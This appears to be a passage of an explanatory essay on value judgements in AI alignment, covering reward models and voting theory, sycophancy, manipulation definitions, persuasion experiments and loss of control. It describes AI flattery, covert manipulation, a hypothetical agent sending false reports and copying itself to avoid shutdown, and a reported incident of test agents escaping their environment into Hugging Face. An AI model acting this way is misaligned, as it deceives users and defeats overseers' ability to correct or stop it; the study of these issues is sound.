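More data would not help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. The Bradley–Terry ranking does match the average if people's preferences vary around that average in the same way for every answer, which is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not claim that the average is always the right goal, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

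Comparisons reveal some information about strength of preference because raters choose less consistently when two answers seem almost equally good. Halpern and colleagues report an odd consequence of this from work by Gölz and others. When each rater makes only one comparison, the average welfare that any method can lose in the worst case grows as raters more consistently choose the answer they prefer. This is because perfectly consistent raters choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

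Under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal much more about how preferences differ. With that data, the developer can see that they have to choose how to weigh different people's preferences. Suppose one answer is worth 2 points to everybody, and another is worth 3 points to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2 points, but somebody who cares about equality will prefer the first, and measuring the points more accurately will not show whether that preference is right.

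Raters can also apply different criteria. In a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in some cases and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
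|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their remedy, which estimates a range of scores for each answer and judges the answer by the bottom 1% of that range. An answer that does well on one criterion and badly on the other then gets a low score. This almost halves the failures with little loss of helpfulness. But someone has to decide how cautious to be, and judging answers by their worst scores would also discourage an opinion about the airport that a minority strongly disliked.

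### Results from voting theory

*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how groups can combine individual preferences into a joint decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it, and they use an example with 23 ballots to show why the choice of rule matters. If we apply those ballots to the airport answers, 4 raters rank them A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

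| Voting rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Give 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the answer with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Follow the majority on each pair, ignoring the narrowest majority if they form a cycle | B, C, A |

Every answer comes first under one of the rules, just as Cole's selection rules admitted different applicants from the same test scores. The developer knows every rater's full ranking, so missing data isn't why the rules produce different winners.

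In 1951, Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a consistent joint ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two alternatives only by how people rank those two, it must follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants. Most voting theorists respond by giving up the second condition. Borda count does so, which is why answer A moved ahead of C when the developer added a copy of B, although no rater had changed their mind about A and C.

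Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback and concludes that no single voting rule is the right one for training AI democratically. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't mean that all rules are equally bad, since a rule that often ignores unanimous preferences is worse than one that never does.

He also draws a stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", from a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can always let at least two people decide their own private matters and also respect every preference that everyone shares. In his example, a prude and a libertine share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may choose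 between reading it himself and nobody reading it, the libertine reads it and the prude does not, although both would have preferred the prude to read it.

Mishra's own example doesn't have this conflict. One of his raters ranks a neutral statement about a political party first, calling the party fascist second, and denying that it is fascist last. The other ranks the denial first, the neutral statement second, and the accusation last. Mishra proposes letting each rater settle one comparison. Here that puts the denial first and the accusation last, which overrides nothing the raters agree on. Sen's conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. A chatbot that answers its users separately can escape it by ignoring people's preferences about other people's conversations. That is also a value judgement, though one many liberals would approve of.

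Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models specifically. They set two requirements. If every rater prefers X to Y, X should get the higher score. If the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it should produce that ranking. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method and a wide family of similar methods can fail both requirements, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking.

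The proof assumes a *linear* reward model, which scores each answer as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so if most comparisons pull them in one direction, the best overall fit can reverse a ranking on which everyone agrees. A model that could score each answer separately would never do this, but it could not score answers that no rater had seen. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to more flexible reward models. None of this shows how often the failure happens in practice, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

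Researchers can treat this failure as an error, because nobody would defend a reward model that contradicts all its raters. Ge and colleagues designed a method for linear models that meets both requirements. It rules out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference, then ranks answers by how many others each one beats in majority comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that breaks the two requirements less often than Bradley–Terry on artificial and real preference data, including data with cycles. The requirements leave most of the choice open, because they apply only when raters are unanimous or majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

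Raters may also learn to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, she can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving it 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whatever she does, so she has no reason to exaggerate, but the result also doesn't reflect how far her view is from the others'.

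Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for methods with this kind of protection. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. A model's effect on everyone's welfare can then be summarised as a single list of numbers, and a developer can search for the model with the highest total welfare. The developer can also add limits, such as a maximum loss for any person or group. One method, picking a person at random and following that person's preferences, gives nobody a reason to lie. A limit on harm protects minorities from the majority, but the developer has to set it, much as the Census Bureau had to set epsilon.

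Results about elections don't always apply to chatbots. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Dai and Fleisig caution against transferring theorems naively. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot's behaviour changes during training, and the chatbot has to answer questions for which no rater has judged a response.

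### Flattery, harm and balance

Human feedback can go wrong even when everyone wants the same thing. In the 2017 research, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so the people watching thought it had succeeded. Chatbots can learn to please raters in a similar way. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief over a correct one.

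On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had. Users soon posted examples of it lavishly praising bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well on the company's usual tests, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

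Most people called this a fault, and they were right. Someone who asks whether her business plan will work wants an accurate answer, and she would stop rating the praise highly if she learned that the plan was hopeless. Her thumbs-up was a bad proxy for what she wanted, just as health-care cost was a bad proxy for medical need. The line between flattery and warmth is partly a matter of taste, however. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company restored the older model for paying customers.

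People disagree more deeply about which answers are harmful. Suppose someone asks how to take an illegal drug with the least danger. One rater thinks an accurate answer will prevent overdoses, and another thinks it will encourage drug use. Evidence about what users do next could settle that dispute, but it would not answer a third rater, who may hold that a company should not help people break the law even if doing so saves some of them. "Balanced" is just as contested. In the airport example, the neutrality group considers an answer that sets out both sides the best available, and the stay-out group considers it the worst.

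If 75 of 100 raters prefer X to Y, the comparison data don't show whether the other 25 overlooked a mistake in Y or hold different values. The Bradley–Terry model treats both kinds of disagreement as random variation around a shared standard. That is sensible for questions of fact, on which a diverse group is often more accurate than its individual members, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. On questions of value, the model lets the majority decide without anyone having argued that it should.

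Researchers often don't state that they are using human feedback as a stand-in for what people want. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* reviewed 281 papers, 75 of which treat alignment mainly as a matter of combining or optimising preferences. These papers usually infer people's values from whatever ratings are available.

### Personalization, constitutions and public votes

*Pluralistic alignment* is research on how AI systems can serve people with conflicting values without forcing one answer on everyone. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions of it in 2024. Asked the airport question, a chatbot could present the whole range of reasonable views, let each user steer it towards the kind of answer they prefer, or give each answer in proportion to its support in the population. The neutrality group would be happiest with the first version, so choosing among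 the three repeats the raters' dispute.

Personalization comes closest to removing the choice. Each of the three groups could have a chatbot that answers the way the group wants, and the student who needs a Pell Grant could hear about it without bothering anyone else. Mishra recommends narrower models for particular groups. Conitzer and colleagues compare personalization to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for the evening. But they warn that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

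Personalization also works badly when an answer affects someone other than the user. Stanford's reviewing assistant could help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh, or it could steer him towards constructive criticism for the sake of the scientists whose papers he reviews. Personalization spares the developer from having to define a good review for everyone, but the developer must still decide which matters should be left to the user.

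Another response is to use written principles. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people list these principles in a document called a constitution. A language model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and a model also makes many of the comparisons that raters would otherwise make. Anthropic's researchers said they had put together their first list "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. The version the company published in 2023 for its chatbot Claude drew on sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI published its own rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, in 2024.

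Outsiders can read and criticise the principles in a published constitution, but nobody can find a value judgement by looking through a million comparisons. Like epsilon, a constitution makes visible a choice that an older method had hidden. Halpern and colleagues observe that the problem of combining preferences reappears "one level up", because people disagree about which principles belong on the list. Principles also conflict. A model told to be both honest and kind must still weigh the two when responding to a bad poem, and that judgement may depend on how it interpreted those words during training.

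The public can help write the list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. The organisers still had to choose whom to invite, how to merge similar statements and how much agreement a statement needed. They chose to invite only Americans, although people all over the world use the product.

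Several researchers have suggested ways of making such procedures easier to check. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury of raters rank the same answers and combining their rankings with a voting rule that the developer has chosen openly. Mishra wants developers to publish the rule together with each model, so that auditors can compare rules across companies. Neither proposal specifies which rule to use, but either could push companies to explain publicly why they chose, for example, instant runoff over Borda count.

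The remaining reply is that a chatbot should do what its user intends. This suits most requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or translating a letter, where nobody else has a reason to object. It also avoids some of the trouble with ratings, because a user who intends to start a sound business doesn't intend to be flattered. But people can intend to hurt others. LaCroix separates the people a system acts for, such as its users and developers, from the people it affects, and observes that a system can serve one group perfectly at the expense of another. A landlord might ask a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before the lease ends. If the letter is what he wanted, he will rate it highly. The tenant gives no rating, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much her interests count.

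## 2019 to 2026: defining manipulation by AI

A chatbot developer could refuse the landlord's request for a frightening letter under a rule against manipulation, but would have to decide which letters the rule covers. A letter that accurately lists the legal costs of staying may scare the tenant as much as one that invents a court order. Most people think manipulating others is usually wrong, but philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, and the engineers and lawmakers who want to keep AI systems from doing it have had to choose between definitions.

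### The smoker and the health assistant

Suppose a man who smokes a pack a day uses a health assistant on his phone. The developer trained it with a reward for every day a user did not smoke. The assistant has learned that pictures affect this man more than statistics do, so it shows him diseased lungs and amputated toes, usually at nine in the evening, when he most wants a cigarette. The pictures are real and the captions are accurate. He never asked for help quitting, but after six weeks he quits.

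Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why this definition is hard to apply. If "bypassing" means that the person doesn't deliberate at all, as people imagine happens with subliminal advertising, the assistant isn't manipulating the smoker, who looks at the pictures and thinks about them. But this reading would also excuse guilt trips and most other familiar examples of manipulation. If "bypassing" covers any influence other than giving reasons, the pictures are manipulative, because he already knew that smoking causes cancer, but so is dressing well for a job interview. The entry describes graphic warnings about smoking as "not obviously manipulative", so they count against the broader reading.

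In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, without the person knowing or being able to find out easily. They think manipulation harms people even when it does them no other harm, because they lose the ability to understand why they act as they do. The smoker sees the pictures but not the calculation behind their timing, so the assistant is probably manipulating him. It might no longer be doing so if it wrote under each picture, "You usually smoke around now, and pictures affect you more than figures."

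The verdict also depends on what has to be hidden for steering to count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. The smoker can easily guess that the assistant is steering him towards quitting. If his insurer paid for the assistant in order to cut its own costs, he might not guess that.

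Critics of the hidden-influence view point out that people usually notice when someone is nagging or guilt-tripping them. Susser and colleagues suspect that the nagger or guilt-tripper has tried to hide their strategy and failed. That explanation is hard to believe in some cases, such as when a teenager asks for a new phone every day.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's levers for belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting that the manipulator considers ideal. A true statement can therefore be manipulative. In one of his examples, Jack and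 Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that her anxiety will make her give in.

In contrast, Noggle doesn't think it is manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the importance it deserves. By the same reasoning, the assistant's pictures are not manipulative if the developer sincerely believes that the smoker fears lung disease too little. They would be manipulative if the developer wanted only to improve the product's success rate and thought the smoker was already frightened enough.

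Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own beliefs because people judge lying that way. Someone who says something false but believes it isn't lying. He therefore accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up fear isn't manipulating anyone, though the racist is doing something else wrong. Other philosophers ask whether the emotion really is out of proportion. Smoking kills up to half of smokers who don't quit, but that figure doesn't determine how frightened a smoker ought to be. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for appropriate emotions.

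His definition is also awkward for software. The assistant may have found the pictures by trial and error, without anyone at the company choosing them. Michael Klenk, who criticises the trickery view in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, proposed a definition in 2022 that suits this case better. He thinks a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The assistant chose the pictures because they worked, and would have chosen a false deadline if that had worked better. On Klenk's definition, it is therefore manipulating the smoker even though everything it showed him was accurate.

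Other philosophers regard some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Their examples include a doctor who shows that he will be upset if a patient refuses a medicine. A single picture puts little pressure on the smoker, but a picture every evening until he quits resembles nagging. Noggle tried to combine trickery and pressure in a single account in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). By 2025 he held that manipulation always works by causing a mistake, and that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own judgement. If the smoker already thinks he should quit, the pictures help him avoid that mistake. If he has decided that the pleasure is worth the risk and quits only to make the pictures stop, the assistant has manipulated him.

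### Four features to measure

Engineers need a definition they can test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and identified four features that a test might look for:

- *Incentive*: changing what people think, want or do increases the system's reward during training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning the effect, instead of producing it by accident.
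- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: on one proposal, the person is worse off than if the system had not acted.

The health assistant has an incentive to influence the smoker because its reward depends on his behaviour. Researchers could test for intent by simulating a smoker who stops responding to pictures and checking whether the assistant switches to something else. Covertness is harder to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. As for harm, the smoker is healthier than he would have been without the assistant.

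Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four into a single definition. The assistant might count as manipulative under a definition that requires only the other three, but not under one that requires harm. They consider it a value-laden problem to decide which influences are harmful, and expect it to be "politically fraught" in realistic cases. Some researchers have avoided this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a maths tutor would be manipulating its students by trying to change what they believe.

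| Definition of manipulation | Is the assistant manipulating the smoker? | What the definition protects |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that avoids deliberation entirely | No | The ability to think before acting |
| Any influence other than giving reasons | Yes | Decisions based only on reasons |
| Hidden influence | Probably, unless it explains its timing | Understanding one's own motives |
| Trickery | No, if the developer sincerely thinks he should be more afraid | Sincerity |
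| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Being shown real reasons |
| Pressure | Yes, if the pictures come every evening | Being able to refuse in peace |
| Covert influence that causes harm | No | The person's welfare |

People could agree on every fact about the assistant and still disagree about which row matters. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no set of conditions fits everything people call manipulation, and that cases only resemble clear examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature people object to is more useful. A developer who learned that users minded the timing of the pictures but not their content could change the timing without defining manipulation.

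No theorem makes the definitions conflict, as one does with fairness criteria. An assistant that answered questions accurately and otherwise left the smoker alone would satisfy all of them. But some people who would otherwise have quit would keep smoking, so the developer would still have to decide how much useful influence to give up.

### Preferences that the AI can change

The smoker resents the pictures in the first week and is grateful for them a year later. Somebody who wants the assistant to do what he prefers has to decide which of these opinions counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem mathematically. They describe a person at each moment by a *cognitive state*, θ, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges an AI system. The system's actions can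 change θ. A designer normally trains the system to maximise a total such as

R_θ(action 1) + R_θ(action 2) + R_θ(action 3) + …,

where R_θ(action) is the value that a person in state θ would give to the action. If the person's state never changes, there is only one θ to use. Otherwise, the designer has to choose one for each term. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best according to every state the person could reach.

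In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates each showing at −100 points, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If the system acts five times and scores each action by Bob's opinion at that moment, converting him loses 100 points at first and then gains 400, for a total of 300. They calculate that converting Bob becomes worthwhile at the third step, when the running total turns positive.

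In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts.

| Judgement that the system serves | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob |
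| The person's at the end | It converts Bob, even if it can act only once |
| The person's at the start | It keeps a believer from changing his mind, and makes Derek a poet |
| What the person would have thought without the system | It can't help people improve on that, and may still make Derek a poet |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how preferences develop | In most of the examples, it can only do nothing |
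| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | It shows clickbait, which people enjoy now and regret later |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it may still make Derek a poet |
| Every set of preferences the person could have | It can act only if all of them prefer this to inaction, so for Bob it does nothing |

These problems all come from how a system treats approval it has created. If it counts that approval, it can score higher by creating more. If it ignores that approval, it gets no credit for changes that people are right to welcome, such as those a good teacher brings about. Requiring every possible version of a person to agree prevents both mistakes, but it also rules out most useful help.

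Existing systems follow some of these rules, though no one chose them on principle. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over time resemble the first row. Ordinary chatbot training resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which gives the model an incentive to flatter them. Training a system to optimize only for immediate results would remove its incentive to influence people gradually, but not its incentive to produce clickbait. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

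Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics can't identify the right rule. They keep the numbers from Bob's example and change the story, and in some versions the influence seems desirable. The smoker might have the same scores as Bob, rating the pictures at −100 now and +100 after he has quit, but many people would want a system to act in the smoker's case and not in Bob's.

One difference is that Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs, while the smoker's rest on true ones. Another possibility is to ask people beforehand. If the smoker had requested help with quitting, his present and future selves might both prefer seeing the pictures to no intervention. But a request can't always settle the matter. In the paper's opening example, Alice tells an assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously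 optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count.

### How the EU and two companies draw the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if this causes somebody significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

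The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on interpreting it, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law firm Freshfields says the guidelines' main example of a manipulative technique is a system that uses background sounds or images to change people's mood, for instance by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour.

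The smoker's pictures come close to that example, yet Article 5 probably permits them because quitting does him no significant harm. If a gambling app used the same pictures and timing to frighten him into placing more bets, it might well break the law. The harm condition therefore settles many of the cases that philosophers wanted a definition of manipulation to settle. Judges must still make a value judgment whenever the effects are mixed. If the pictures gave the man panic attacks, for example, a court might have to weigh the attacks against his healthier lungs.

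The law is less clear about intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. Freshfields reports that incidental manipulation may sometimes fall outside the ban. An assistant that discovered the pictures for itself could fit either description. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommended attributing intent to a system that can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective, so that a lasting pattern would count and a random accident would not. It also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, which usually but not always accompanies manipulation.

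AI companies have used different criteria. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The health assistant would not reach this threshold, regardless of how many smokers it frightened. The company has to decide which situations are high-stakes and how much harm is severe.

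OpenAI moved in the other direction. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities the company would track, alongside cyberattacks and help with weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying it would deal with the risk by other means, including its rules for model behaviour and a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The revised framework covered severe dangers that, among other criteria, were either sudden or impossible to undo. Whether persuasion qualifies depends partly on how long its effects last, which researchers can measure.

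### Experiments on persuasion

The largest recent test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. The preprint, first released in June and later extended, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

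| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

The debaters had prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Without those limits, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds.

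The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects faded. In a follow-up survey a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to give. These results support treating persuasion as less permanent than a pandemic, but persuasion the day before an election can still influence votes even if its effect fades within a year.

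These results show that AI systems can be very persuasive, but not that they manipulated anybody. Good arguments and bad ones could both produce a shift of 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible reasons why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim may add a little weight, in which case participants may simply have been responding to reasons. Or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, a system that exploited this shortcut without people noticing would be manipulating them. The data don't show which explanation is right.

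Other experiments build manipulation into their design by giving chatbots hidden objectives. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which such chatbots steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the researchers had not told them which tactics to use. This is better evidence of manipulation because the chatbots hid their purpose and the decisions were bad for users. But the researchers had to decide beforehand which decisions were bad, which is harder for leaving a marriage, for example, than for making a fraudulent investment.

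### Provable falsehoods

People who can't agree on a definition might still agree to forbid AI systems from deceiving people with provably false statements. Lying to influence a decision is wrong for almost every reason in the table of definitions. It hides the real reason for the influence, gives people false beliefs and often harms them. Fact-checkers can also identify a false statement without deciding how frightened a smoker should be. Few people would defend one example in the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pretend to be a friend or relative.

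The experiments strengthen the case for such a rule. Participants in the Oxford and AISI study seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If users can't recognize false claims, developers have good reason to check what their systems tell people.

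The rule would still miss many cases of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues gave the example of someone who tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep him from boarding a flight. Jack's reminder about Jill's job and the smoker's pictures were also true. Nagging need not involve any claim. The rule can also catch cases that aren't manipulation, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy by mistake.

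Somebody must also decide what counts as proof. A chatbot that tells a patient "any dose of radiation can cause cancer" is following the linear model that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, but scientists can't yet confirm that model at low doses. Whether a fact-checker allows the sentence might depend on how strict they are, and a patient who refuses a useful scan because of the claim could be seriously harmed.

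A broader rule could require AI systems to disclose that they are AI and whose interests they serve. This would help people who object to hidden influence, and outsiders could check whether a company complied, but it might not make the systems less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

Accurate persuasion can also be objectionable for reasons unrelated to the person being persuaded. In the same study, accurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as inaccurate ones, so a truthful system could still be very influential. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a company's chatbot argued well for the new airport and refused to argue against it, the airport's opponents would have reason to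 complain even if every sentence passed a fact-check.

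## 2018 to 2026: loss of control over AI, and whether everyone objects to it

The airport's opponents could object to a persuasive chatbot because other people wanted the airport. Some researchers think the most serious problem in AI alignment has no such opposing sides. This problem is *loss of control*, a situation in which AI systems act and nobody can direct, correct or stop them.

Suppose a port uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, to schedule its cranes. The owners want ships unloaded quickly, the dockers want proper breaks, and the neighbours want quiet nights. They will disagree about how the agent should balance these aims, much as people disagree about fairness criteria. Now suppose the agent starts sending false reports to the owners, the dockers' union and the port inspector, and copies itself to other computers so that nobody can switch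 it off. All three groups can now get what they want only by luck, and none of them has gained from the agent's independence.

### Trying to do what people want

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback, called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He deliberately limited the definition to getting a system to try to do the right thing, and left out the question of what the right thing is.

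He compared an aligned system to a human assistant who tries her hardest to do what her employer wants. If she buys him apples when he prefers oranges, she is wrong about what he wants but is still trying to provide it. Learning more about him would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. By the same reasoning, the port's agent is aligned if it runs the cranes at night because it wrongly believes the owners want this, and misaligned if it knows they don't and hides the night work from them.

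On this definition, the problem remains whatever goal people choose. A court that wants equal error rates can get them with a calculation like the one Hardt and colleagues described, and anyone with the records can check the result, so the hard part is choosing the criterion. But even if the port voted for a balance between speed, rest and quiet that everybody accepted, it would still need a reliable way to make a very capable agent pursue that balance.

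Christiano warned that developers cannot assume a system wants what they trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people do not try to have as many children as possible. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described the stereotypical bad case, in which a system wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Jha and colleagues explain that such a system could be hard to detect because, if people would interfere with its goal once they discovered it, the system has an incentive to conceal the goal until they no longer can. A system with the wrong goal also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, whereas several of Darlington's criteria of test fairness moved closer together as the test improved.

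### Agreement between rivals

If loss of control harms everybody, people with opposed interests should object to it, and to a large extent they do. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement from their 2024 meeting in Venice, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, warned that loss of human control or malicious use could have "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the statements from each of the first three meetings.

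At a later meeting in Shanghai, Chinese and foreign scientists called for "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the World AI Conference there, reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned that systems able to improve themselves could escape control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods of assessing loss-of-control risk among the work that countries should pursue.

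Scientists who attend such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues, so agreement between governments is stronger evidence. According to NDTV's *Explained*, a framework released under China's internet regulator in 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Four days later, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

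They have not agreed on what to do. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development. In September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, the state newspaper *China Daily* described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China relies on state standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Brian Tse, who runs a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

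### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber-security test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

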